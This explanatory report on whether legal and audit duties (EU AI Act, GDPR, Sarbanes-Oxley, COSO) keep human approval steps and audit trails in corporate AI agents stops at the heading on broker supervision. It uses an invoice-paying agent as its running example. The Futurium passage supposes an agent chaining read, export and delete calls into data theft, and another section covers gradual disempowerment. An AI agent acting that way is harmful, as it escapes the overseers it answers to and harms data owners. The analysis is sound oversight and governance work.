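# Do compliance duties keep human approval and audit trails in corporate AI agents?

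## Approval steps, audit trails and the claim that regulation keeps them in demand

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps by using software tools, such as a payment system or a code repository. A chatbot might draft a reply for a person to act on, but an agent also acts, for example by changing a record, sending a message or releasing a payment. A company that buys an agent therefore has to decide which steps a person must approve and what records to keep of what happened.

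An approval step is a point at which an agent must stop until a person accepts or rejects its proposed action. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of what an agent and the people around it did, which the company keeps so that others can check it later. Many buyers of agents are subject to laws and internal controls that call for human oversight, sign-off or records. One such law is the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. The optimistic argument is that if buyers need these features to stay within the law, vendors will keep building them, whether or not anyone in the market cares about human control for its own sake.

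### An agent that pays invoices

A company that receives 10,000 supplier invoices a month might give the work to an agent. The agent opens each email or PDF and extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account. It then compares the invoice with the company's purchase order and the warehouse's note that the goods arrived. If all three match, it picks a ledger account, enters the payment in the bank's system and files the documents. Most invoices are routine, but a few are duplicates, exceed the agreed price or carry a new bank account number because a fraudster sent a convincing email.

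The company could have a person approve every payment, which would mean about 480 approvals each working day. At two minutes each, they would take about 333 hours a month, or roughly two full-time jobs. With the same approval step in the software, spending ten seconds on each would take 28 hours a month, but the approver could probably check little beyond the supplier's name and the amount.

A person could instead approve a plan. Suppose the agent proposes to pay 9,400 invoices in Friday's run, hold 350 and send 250 back to suppliers with a question. The finance manager changes what she dislikes and accepts the rest, exercising judgement over the whole month's work without seeing any of the invoices.

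A third possibility is exception handling, in which the agent pays the invoices that match and passes the rest to a person. If one invoice in twenty fails to match, that person sees 500 a month, or around 24 a day, which leaves time to check each one properly. The rule that sorts the invoices then matters a lot, because a fraudulent invoice with matching paperwork never reaches a person.

Finally, the agent could pay everything and leave a log, which the financial controller reads after the month ends. She may spot a wrong payment and even get the money back, but she cannot stop the payment from going out.

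Companies can mix these. Ours might let the agent pay familiar suppliers up to £500 without human review, but require approval whenever a supplier's bank account has changed.

### Five levels, from operator to observer

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) ranks positions like these on a five-level scale taken from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). Sheldon Mills wrote the review, published in July 2026, for the board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK financial regulator, on how AI could transform retail finance by 2030 and beyond. Scales like this are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses the same five levels, traces such scales back to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. The five-level scale is distinctive in naming each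 level after the human's role.

| Level | The human's role | The invoice agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator: uses the AI on demand | A clerk works through the invoices and has the agent find a purchase order or summarise a contract |
| L2 | Collaborator: plans and acts together with the AI | Clerk and agent divide the invoices between them; the clerk can edit the plan and take over any item |
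| L3 | Consultant: gives guidance while the AI leads | The agent draws up the payment run, the finance manager comments, and the agent redraws it |
| L4 | Approver: signs off key steps | The agent checks the invoices and prepares the payments; a person releases them |
| L5 | Observer: monitors outcomes | The agent pays within preset limits and writes a log; the controller reads it |

In Mills's five-level scheme, plan approval belongs at L2 and L3, exception handling at L4, and reading the log at L5. Approval of every payment also belongs at L4, even though it sounds like the tightest control, because the agent has already done all the work leading up to a payment by the time the clerk sees it. The scale measures how much the agent does without a person, and the number of approvals is a poor guide to that.

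The labels are also less precise than the column suggests. Mills describes the consultant in one place as a human who decides on the AI's recommendation, and in another as a human who gives guidance while the AI leads. For our finance manager those are different jobs. The two sources also differ at L4. For Feng and colleagues, the agent contacts the approver only when it can't resolve something alone, such as a missing password or a consequential action that needs sign-off. One of Mills's examples is a customer who authorises each step of a switch between savings accounts. So "approver" covers both the clerk who releases all 10,000 payments and the clerk who sees 500 of them. At L5, Feng and colleagues leave the user with only activity logs and an emergency off-switch, while Mills's observers can step in when the system leaves its agreed limits. A buyer therefore learns rather little from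 a vendor's promise of "human approval" until it is clear which of these roles the vendor is offering.

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. Developers can keep even a very capable agent at a low level of autonomy by making it consult the user before each action. If that is right, a customer can order an approval step as a feature, however capable the agent is.

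Mills expects retail finance to sort tasks by risk rather than move everything to L5, with more automation where work is routine and easy to reverse, and stronger controls where an action is high in value or matters to a customer. He found that most early deployments left people as operators or collaborators, with coding tools further along. But he also thinks firms could move significantly up the scale by 2030. At the top, the observer level, the audit trail remains but the approval step is gone, so firms can keep audit trails without keeping approval steps.

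### What a record contains, and what oversight means

Suppose one of the 10,000 invoices is the fraudster's. An ordinary audit trail might show that the invoice arrived at 9.02, that the agent matched it to an order a few seconds later, that a clerk approved it at 11.40 and that the bank sent the money at noon. These entries can all be accurate and still not explain why the clerk approved a payment to a stranger's account.

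TechTarget, a publication on business technology, distinguishes this kind of log from what it calls a decision trail. This report calls the latter a decision record, meaning an audit trail entry that also shows what evidence was available, what the reviewer saw and who decided. For the fraudulent invoice, it would show that the bank account had changed three days earlier, and whether the approval screen displayed that change or only a green tick and a total. From the ordinary log, the company can't tell whether the clerk saw the warning and clicked through it, which would be a problem with the clerk or his workload, or whether the screen never showed it, which would be a problem with the software.

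Human oversight is a broader term than approval steps or audit trails. It means the ability of a named person to understand, monitor, override and stop an AI system, and approving each action is only one form of it. The controller with her log and an off-switch exercises some oversight without approving any actions, while the clerk who has ten seconds to approve each invoice may oversee very little. Mills writes that having a person "in the loop" will not be enough. In his view, firms will have to specify what that person is supposed to do, what information they get, when they can intervene and how the firm records a challenge.

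### Why it matters whether the demand lasts

Human approval takes time and costs money. A vendor whose invoice agent needs no approver can offer customers a saving of two salaries and same-day payment to suppliers. If the agent makes few mistakes, that is a strong offer, and a competitor that requires sign-off has to explain what customers get for the extra cost. Buyers may therefore choose agents without approval steps simply to save money, even if none of them dislikes human control.

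Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe where this pressure could lead in *Gradual Disempowerment*. In their scenario, firms that keep strict human oversight lose to firms that cede control to AI, similar things happen in politics and culture, and people may permanently lose their influence over the economy, politics and culture without any AI system ever seizing power. They list rules that mandate human oversight among the possible remedies, but expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a company gives up by following a rule, the stronger its incentive to evade it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques the scenario.

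If firms are under pressure to remove people from the process, buyers with legal duties might counter it. A bank or a listed company can't always choose the cheapest agent, because it may have to show a regulator or an auditor who authorised a payment. If enough such buyers spend enough, vendors have a commercial reason to keep people in the process, which would be much more reliable than goodwill. Mills comes close to this view in his forecasts for one sector in one country. He expects firms to need audit trails, accountability and oversight even if the underlying technology changes, and he describes good governance as a source of competitive advantage.

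### The claim in four premises

Put as an argument, the claim needs four things to be true.

1. Buyers have duties that require sign-off or records. A duty here is something with a penalty attached, such as a statute, a regulator's rule or a control that the company's auditors test. The premise fails if the legal texts, read closely, pass over most of the agents that companies actually buy. It also fails if a company can satisfy them with a written policy and a dashboard, so that no person has to accept anything and no log has to outlive the week. The invoice agent is a useful test because it is so ordinary. A law written with hiring or policing in mind may have nothing to say about it.

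2. These duties reach vendors through purchasing. Typically one company owes the duty and another builds the software. Somebody on the buyer's side, in legal or internal audit, has to turn the duty into a line in a tender or a contract, and a vendor who can't meet that line has to lose the sale. If buyers ask for a security certificate and never mention approval steps, the premise is false. The same goes if they buy whatever is cheapest and build their own controls around it. There is a subtler way to fail, too: vendors might supply logs to every customer because engineers need them to find bugs. The logs would then exist, but the law would deserve no credit for them.

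3. The resulting features work. An approval step works if people stop bad payments that would otherwise have gone out. A company could test this by slipping 100 invoices with altered bank details in among the 10,000 and counting how many its clerks reject. An audit trail works if an outsider can use it to establish what happened and who was responsible. The premise fails if reviewers wave nearly everything through, for instance because of approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as similar requests accumulate. It fails for records if the log leaves the outsider guessing.

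4. The demand survives more autonomous rivals. Suppose an agent comes to market that pays invoices with fewer errors than the clerks who used to check them, at a fraction of the cost. If regulated buyers switch to it and drop the approval step, and their regulators and auditors let them, the premise is false. It is also false if lawmakers relax the duties to let them switch, or if companies without such duties take the business away from companies that have them. Since an agent at the observer level still writes a log, the premise could hold for audit trails and fail for approval steps.

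The conclusion depends on all four premises. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it were, the chance of all four being true would be about 41 per cent. The first, second and fourth concern whether companies go on buying these features, and the third concerns whether the features are worth having. If only the third were false, companies would keep paying for approval steps that stop nothing for as long as the law required them. This is usually called paper compliance, which means meeting a requirement in form, with documents and signatures, without changing what happens. A vendor's sales figures would look the same whether or not the steps worked, so strong demand doesn't show that anyone is in control.

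## What EU law requires on oversight, logs and automated decisions

The first of the four premises is that buyers of AI agents have duties that call for sign-off or records. Two EU laws bear directly on this premise. The AI Act imposes oversight and logging duties for a class of "high-risk" systems, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that machines alone make about people. The AI Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. When a company buys an agent, the vendor is usually the provider and the company is the deployer.

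### Which agents count as high-risk

The AI Act doesn't define "agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents still meet every element of the Act's definition of an AI system, and that their legal treatment depends on what they do and whose rights they affect. Being an AI system brings few duties by itself. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that most of the Act's substantive obligations apply only to high-risk systems, and that an agent isn't necessarily high-risk.

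The European Commission's *Article 6* page lists two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first covers AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, that need an outside safety assessment. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III, which span eight areas, including employment, education, policing and access to essential services such as credit. Classification starts from the purpose the provider specifies for the system, according to the Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*.

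Neither route applies to our invoice agent. Nannini and colleagues classify a very similar agent as high-risk only if it also assesses creditworthiness. They classify customer-service agents as high-risk only when they feed into credit or insurance decisions, and they list no high-risk trigger for coding agents. A recruitment agent is high-risk outright. So a company could buy agents for its help desk, software team and accounts department without taking on any of the Act's high-risk duties.

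The company could also make the invoice agent high-risk without meaning to. If it let the agent set payment terms for individual customers according to how likely they are to pay, the agent would be high-risk, because Annex III includes assessing the creditworthiness of natural persons. The same assessment of a limited company would not count. Annex III also includes monitoring and evaluating workers, so the agent would be high-risk if a manager had it rate the clerks on how quickly they clear their approvals.

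Under Article 6(3), a system whose use is listed in Annex III is still not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence a decision. The exemption can apply to systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect patterns or deviations in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or do preparatory work for an assessment. The Act's preamble gives examples of modest tasks, such as sorting incoming documents into categories or spotting duplicates among applications.

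A system on the Annex III list is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things like their work performance, reliability or finances. The vendor of a hiring agent that ranks applicants therefore can't claim the exemption for preparatory tasks on the grounds that the recruiter still picks whom to interview. The rule makes sense because if the agent ranks 200 applicants and the recruiter reads only the top 20, the ranking alone decides the outcome for the other 180. An agent that only converts CVs into a common format can still use the exemption, but a credit-scoring agent almost never can, because scoring a person's ability to repay is profiling. The profiling rule doesn't affect the invoice agent, because it only removes an exemption for uses already on the list.

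A provider that relies on the Article 6(3) exemption must document its reasoning before the product goes on sale and register the system. Splitting a product into smaller pieces may not avoid high-risk classification. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, interprets the Commission's draft guidelines as counting agentic components that jointly influence an Annex III decision as one system. The Act required the guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the Commission released its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) for comment only in May, and they remain a draft.

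General-purpose agents leave a larger gap. If a company buys one and uses it to screen job applications, Article 25 makes the company the provider of a high-risk system, with all the design duties that follow. The original vendor must then supply documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, sets out this duty to cooperate in more detail and makes a breach punishable by a fine, but keeps the exception. A vendor can therefore rule out high-risk use in its terms and leave the customer to work out the logging alone.

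### Logs that last six months

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and that help the provider monitor it after sale and the deployer monitor it in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera feed against a database. Those contents include the identity of the people who verified a match.

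The Act expressly requires an audit trail from a hiring agent, but it doesn't expressly require a record of which recruiter looked at an application and what was on their screen. The draft standard on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), follows the same pattern. Its contents list has headings for events relevant to hazards, substantial modifications and the deployer's monitoring needs, but it mentions "natural persons involved in review" only under biometric identification.

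Article 19 requires providers to keep any of these logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Other laws can change the period, and financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial law already requires. The six-month minimum is long enough to make logging a real duty, but short for anyone who wants to contest a decision. A rejected job applicant who complains in the eighth month may find that the vendor and the employer have both lawfully deleted the record.

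### Article 14 and the missing approval rule

Article 14 is the Act's provision on human oversight. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build the measures into the software, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Paragraph 4 then lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". For a hiring agent that ranks applicants and sends out rejections, the list might come to something like this:

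| Ability in Article 14(4) | What it could mean for a recruiter |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows that the agent handles career breaks badly, and she would notice if rejections doubled in a week |
| (b) Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny | Her training and the screen remind her that a high rank can make an ordinary CV look better |
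| (c) Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether a score of 72 is a probability, a percentile or a count of matching keywords |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can interview someone the agent ranked low, or withdraw a rejection |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | She can halt a batch of rejections halfway and leave the remaining applications open |

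None of these five abilities requires a person to approve each action before the agent takes it. A recruiter could have all five while letting the agent send rejections, checking the figures every afternoon and reversing the rejections she disagrees with. She would be an observer on the five-level scale that Mills uses.

Paragraph 5 supports this reading because it contains an explicit approval rule. A deployer of remote biometric identification may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. If the rest of Article 14 already required someone to confirm every output, paragraph 5 would add little except the second person.

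Article 14(3) can still lead to approval steps, because it requires oversight to be commensurate with the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. A company can withdraw a rejection email the next day with an apology, but if the agent has meanwhile signed a contract with another candidate, the recruiter could have overridden that only beforehand. Article 14 therefore probably requires some kind of advance check where an action is serious and hard to undo. This need not be an approval step, since a provider could have the agent hold every outgoing decision for 48 hours, whether or not the recruiter looks at it in that time.

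In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) turn the Act's requirements into checks that an assessor could carry out. They propose seven for human oversight, including whether an operator can take manual control at any time and whether the system keeps tamper-evident logs. They divide the checks into "controls", which cover processes and safeguards, and "tests", which measure how a system behaves. Technical robustness has several tests, but all seven oversight checks are controls, so a company could pass every one without anybody measuring whether its reviewers catch mistakes.

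### What the buyer owes, and the fines

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's own duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. A recruiter who needs a director's permission to depart from the system's ranking, for example, lacks authority, and one whose manager expects 400 decisions in a morning arguably lacks support. The deployer must also monitor the system and, if it has reason to think that normal use presents a risk, suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

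The overseers' daily work depends heavily on the provider. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use, but lets it decide how to organise its own staff to carry out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. If the instructions for a hiring agent call for a person to confirm every rejection, the employer is legally required to have someone do so. If they call for a weekly review of a sample, that may be enough. An approval step can therefore be a legal requirement for one product but not for a competing one. A provider that wants to advertise low staffing costs has a reason to ask for as little oversight as it thinks an authority will accept.

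Article 99 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for providers and deployers that breach these duties. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, and the 2026 amendment extends this to "small mid-caps", firms that have just outgrown that category. On a turnover of €100 million, the maximum would be €3 million for a small mid-cap and €15 million for a company that doesn't qualify as one.

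National authorities will supervise most buyers. The amendment gives the AI Office, a body within the European Commission, exclusive supervision of many systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions that include some financial institutions. The AI Office would usually supervise a hiring agent from a large AI laboratory, while a national authority would supervise a start-up's agent running on the same laboratory's model. The AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover until a company complies.

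### Later dates and unfinished standards

Regulators cannot yet impose such a fine for poor oversight of an agent, because the high-risk duties do not apply yet. The duties for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date moved by a year, to 2 August 2028. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that these fixed dates replaced the Commission's original idea of tying the start to whether supporting measures were ready.

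In the preamble to the European Union's amending regulation, lawmakers explain that they moved the date because standards, guidance and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were late. They also thought keeping the date would raise companies' costs by more than it was worth. They did not rewrite Articles 12, 14, 19 or 26. But for AI in regulated products, the Commission can now limit several duties, including oversight and logging, where sector law already gives equivalent protection. The lawmakers also softened the Act's general duty on staff training in AI, so companies no longer have to ensure any particular level of knowledge. They kept the stricter rule on trained overseers for high-risk systems.

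There is also a grace period, which may matter more than the delay. The high-risk rules will apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. One lawful sale of that type and model before the date is enough to qualify. A vendor that sells its first copy of a hiring agent in November 2027 could still sell identical copies in 2029, and neither it nor its customers would owe the duties above. If a system is intended for use by public authorities, however, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Vendors often replace the language model inside an agent, and it is unclear under the regulation whether doing so in an otherwise identical product counts as a significant change. If it doesn't, quite a few agents could stay outside the rules for years.

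The missing standards are technical documents that would describe effective oversight in practice for vendors. Once the EU has formally recognised such a harmonised standard, a provider that follows it can presume that it meets the corresponding part of the Act. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, first drafted one text for several duties. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), a listing by Serbia's standards institute, identifies it as prEN 18229-1, subtitled "Logging, transparency and human oversight". CEN and CENELEC have since split the text, and the May 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1 covers only logging. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists transparency as Part 2.

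Human oversight is now covered in Part 3 of the *AI trustworthiness framework*. DIN (2026), Germany's standards institute, lists the draft as published on 7 August 2026 and open for public comment until 7 October. The part on logging is slightly further along, but Smith (2026) stressed in June, in *Two standards, one architecture*, that neither it nor the international standard it builds on was final.

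To save time, the standards bodies adopted an exceptional shortcut, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If national members support a draft at the comment stage, the bodies can publish it without a further formal vote and deal with the comments in the next version. If the oversight draft takes this route, an objection about agents raised this autumn could miss the first edition. Nannini and colleagues report that the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026, so for now vendors have mostly the wording of Article 14 and their own judgement to go on.

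### Article 22 of the GDPR and the token human

The GDPR has applied since 2018, so unlike the AI Act's oversight duties, it already binds companies that use agents. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention, which roughly match our credit and hiring agents. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Fines for breaching these rights can reach €20 million or 4 per cent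 of worldwide turnover.

The invoice agent will rarely trigger Article 22, because most of its decisions concern companies. Holding a sole trader's invoice for a week probably isn't significant enough to trigger it, but dropping that trader as a supplier might be.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so companies have an incentive to add a human reviewer, however brief the review. Suppose a hiring agent scores 2,000 applicants. A recruiter who confirms each result in ten seconds needs under six hours, while one who spends five minutes on each application needs about 167 hours. On paper, a person makes the decision in both cases. European data protection authorities warn in their guidelines on automated decisions, revised in 2018, that a company can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence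 to change the decision, and the oversight must be more than a token gesture. An outsider will find it hard to check this from an ordinary log.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice also made it harder to avoid the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, set out in Article 22. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding on the contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges also worried that applicants would otherwise be left with a gap in protection, because the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated, and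 the agency that could explain it would have owed them nothing under Article 22.

For agents, this means that a decision may count as automated even when a person takes the final step. If an employer buys applicant scores from a vendor and its recruiter rejects everyone who scores below 60, the vendor may already have made the decision in the legal sense. It is debatable how far the ruling applies beyond credit scoring, and it sets no numerical threshold for "strongly". A company that wants to show that its reviewers matter would benefit from knowing how often they depart from the score. If they never did so in 2,000 cases, the company would find it hard to convince a regulator that their review affected the outcome.

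The AI Act creates a similar temptation for vendors, because Article 6(3) exempts systems that don't materially influence a decision. Even if a human reviewer does nothing, a vendor can point to her as the supposed decision-maker and argue that its product is exempt from the oversight duties meant to make her review effective. The profiling rule blocks this argument for hiring and credit agents that evaluate people, where the temptation would be strongest.

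The 2026 amendment to the AI Act did not change the GDPR, but the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a companion bill in November 2025. Under that proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the same decision. Fully automated decisions would then be lawful more often, so the company would have less need to involve a human, whether as a formality or as a real decision-maker. Applicants would keep the right to ask for a human afterwards, so some of the demand for human review would move from every case to the contested ones.

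### Can anyone follow an agent closely enough to stop it?

Article 14 seems written for an overseer who watches a system work, notices something odd and presses a stop button. This suits agents poorly. Ours could finish sending 2,000 rejections in a few minutes, before the recruiter found the button. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems intended to run largely without human involvement. They think the Act tacitly assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable and that each human actor has a well-defined role. These assumptions are all less likely to hold for an agent that picks its own tools and changes its plan midway.

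One response is to ask for much finer oversight. The opening post of *Article 14 at runtime*, a discussion on the European Commission's Futurium forum, describes a hypothetical agent with permission to read, export and delete data. Each call looks harmless alone, but in sequence they amount to theft. The post concludes that Article 14 requires a recorded decision to allow, deny or send to a person every consequential action. It also promotes an open-source tool that makes such records. One commenter objects that we don't regulate banks by reviewing every employee's keystrokes, and that it would be better to ask why anyone gave the agent those three permissions together. The post's defender answers that banks do score every transaction automatically and show people only a small share of them. Neither side wants a person to approve every action.

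The Act's text partly supports the reply on proportionality. Paragraph 3 of Article 14 requires oversight to be "commensurate" with risk, autonomy and context, and the article doesn't require anyone to watch each step as it happens. A provider can deal with an agent's speed by slowing the few actions that matter, for instance by holding rejections overnight or capping how many the agent sends in an hour. But more autonomy calls for stronger measures, other things being equal, even if these are limits and delays instead of approval steps. "Commensurate" can't sensibly mean that people may oversee an agent less because its maker designed it to run alone.

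Proportionality helps less when the overseer can't understand what the agent is doing. A recruiter can't monitor an agent for anomalies or interpret its rankings if its way of ranking has drifted since she learned how it works and nobody can trace how. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. If they are right, a vendor may not sell such an agent for hiring or credit, but the law does not similarly bar selling one to pay invoices.

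## What financial controls and sector rules require

The high-risk duties in the EU AI Act do not cover the invoice agent, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does if the company that uses it has shares listed in the United States. Congress passed that law in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, to make managers answer for the controls behind their published figures. An agent that pays 10,000 invoices a month is part of those controls. Rules for single industries, such as broking or medicines, vary in whether they require a person to make a decision or only require the firm to keep a record of it.

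### Who answers for the accounts

Under section 302 of the Act, the chief executive and chief financial officer personally certify each quarterly and annual report. They confirm that they are responsible for the company's controls and have told the auditors about significant weaknesses and any fraud by staff with an important role in those controls. Under section 404, management assesses each year whether the company's "internal control over financial reporting" works. At larger companies, the outside auditor gives a separate opinion on those controls. Under section 906, executives who knowingly certify a non-compliant report face up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if they do so wilfully.

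Internal control over financial reporting is the process that gives reasonable assurance that a company's accounts are reliable. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, includes in this process keeping reasonably detailed records and spending money only as management has authorised. A US statute from 1977 allows that authorisation to be "general or specific", so these rules don't require approval of each payment. A finance manager who releases one payment gives specific authorisation, while a policy of paying every invoice under £5,000 that matches an order gives general authorisation. An agent that pays within such a policy has management's authority even if nobody looks at the payment.

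A company must disclose a fault in its financial controls as a "material weakness" only if the fault creates a reasonable possibility of a material error in its accounts. Paying £8,000 to a fraudster wouldn't materially distort the accounts of a company with £2 billion in revenue, but a fault that books a whole category of invoices in the wrong quarter could.

### May the agent create and approve a payment?

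Segregation of duties means that whoever starts a transaction may not also approve it. The rule comes from the control framework that most listed companies use for their assessment under section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley, though the act itself doesn't contain the phrase. COSO, a group of five US accounting and auditing associations, last revised the framework in 2013. It calls for management to separate incompatible duties or, where that isn't possible, to use an alternative control. In a traditional accounts department, one clerk sets up suppliers, another enters invoices and a third releases the money, so a dishonest clerk needs an accomplice.

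An agent that enters the invoice and also releases the payment combines two of those jobs, which is probably acceptable in itself. Accounting software has paid matched invoices automatically for decades. Auditors accept this because a department head has already approved the purchase order, a warehouse worker has confirmed the delivery and someone else has entered the supplier's bank details. The software only checks that the records agree. An agent that pays matched invoices is similar, as long as it can't create or alter the records it matches them against. If it can also raise purchase orders, or change a supplier's bank details in response to an email, it can approve a payment that it set up itself, and a fraudster has to fool only the agent.

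COSO's February 2026 guidance, *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI*, follows the same logic. In one of its examples, an agent that reconciles accounts posts an entry by itself only when its confidence in the match is above a threshold that the company has validated and no policy exception applies. Everything else goes to a person, with enough context to judge it. Changing the threshold requires approval from several people, logged evidence and a check on a sample of the entries that follow.

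The threshold warrants extra care because changing it can approve many payments at once. Suppose 9,500 of the month's invoices clear the threshold and 500 go to a clerk. Someone who lowers it so that 9,800 clear has in effect approved 300 more payments a month with one settings change. COSO lists "threshold creep" among the risks and wants companies to separate the people who can configure an AI system from those who approve or review its output. For the invoice agent, segregation of duties then applies mainly to the settings and the exceptions, and routine payments need only a full audit trail.

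### May a second agent approve?

The company might instead have a second agent approve what the first one proposes. COSO leaves some room for this, since it lists comparing outputs from independent models as one way to run a control and accepts automated as well as human validation when a company changes an AI system. But in its reconciliation example, the exceptions go to a person.

How well two agents segregate duties depends on how independent they are. Suppose each misses one forged invoice in 50. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in 2,500. If they run on the same model and read the same convincing email, they will tend to miss the same forgeries, and together they may still miss almost one in 50.

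Segregation of duties is also meant to stop dishonest staff, and the number of agents matters even less for that purpose, because an administrator who can rewrite both agents' instructions controls both sides of the transaction. A second agent would be a more credible check if it ran on a different model, compared the bank account with a source the first agent can't edit, and had an administrator in another department. A company would still need a named employee to be responsible for the control, because the executives who certify the accounts can't delegate that duty to software.

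### What the named person must be able to show

To test a control over payments, an auditor might pick 40 approvals from the year and ask for the evidence behind each. Auditors of listed companies follow standards from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), and under those standards it isn't enough to ask the clerk who approved the payments whether she reviewed the invoices. In a 2013 practice alert, the board's staff warned that a sign-off alone is little or no evidence that a review was effective. The auditor will want to know what the clerk looked at, what would have made her reject a payment, which items she queried and how she settled them. An approval log with her name and the time records none of this, so she needs something close to a decision record.

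How much evidence the company needs about the agent depends on what the clerk does with its output. COSO calls it "reliance" when management depends on an AI system's output as part of the evidence that a financial control works. If the clerk approves a payment because the agent showed a green tick, the company is relying on the agent and should keep the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it chose any samples, and record how staff resolved exceptions. If the clerk redoes the match herself, for all the invoices or for a sample, and documents what she found, the company isn't relying on the agent and can keep less evidence about it.

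A company can therefore spend its money on human work or on records. At two minutes per invoice, redoing the match on a 5 per cent sample of our 10,000 invoices would take about 17 hours a month, while checking them all would take 333. I expect many companies to choose records, since a vendor can build the record-keeping once and supply it to every customer.

An agent is harder to audit than the older matching software in that its language model may treat two similar invoices differently. An auditor can test a fixed rule once and, if nobody has changed it, assume that it treats every invoice alike. COSO advises companies to treat a language model's outputs as claims that need validation. Buyers therefore have a reason to let the agent read the PDFs and leave the matching to a fixed rule.

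Companies may not be ready to answer such questions. EY, which audits companies and advises them on controls, finds that many can control the final output but can't consistently show how they reached it, including what the human reviewer did.

### What COSO, the PCAOB and the SEC have said about AI

COSO's February 2026 paper is advice. KPMG (2026) distinguishes it from COSO's frameworks, which go through a formal process and set authoritative expectations. A company can ignore the paper without breaking the law, but its auditor may well ask what it did instead. The paper also doesn't call for human involvement at every step. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* summarises the approach as matching review, approval and segregation of duties to the risk of each use and to how far the AI's output drives decisions.

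The PCAOB is still collecting views on how to update auditing standards for AI in financial reporting. It asked for public comment in 2026, and its Office of the Chief Auditor is setting up a process for novel questions, according to CalCPA, California's professional body for accountants. The board has already changed its standards on auditors' own use of data analysis. It explained in the Federal Register (2024) that it wanted reliance on such tools to lead fewer auditors to sign a report without sufficient evidence. These amendments apply to audits of the 2026 calendar year.

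Under one part of the amendments, when a company gives its auditor electronic copies of documents that came from outsiders, such as supplier invoices, the auditor must test either whether the company has modified them or the controls over how it receives and processes them. This means the auditor now has to examine the invoice agent, since it opens the emails and files the PDFs.

Some companies may have AI in their accounts without deciding to buy an agent. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), a US body that represents audit firms, warned in August of "invisible AI" inside ordinary accounting systems, which can change how work reaches reviewers and what the evidence looks like. Finance directors may therefore have to explain to auditors an agent they never approved.

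The SEC's rules on internal control predate AI agents and don't mention them. The rules impose a general duty on listed companies, with severe penalties for breaching it, but the only guidance on how that duty applies to agents is voluntary.

### Brokers must supervise and keep records

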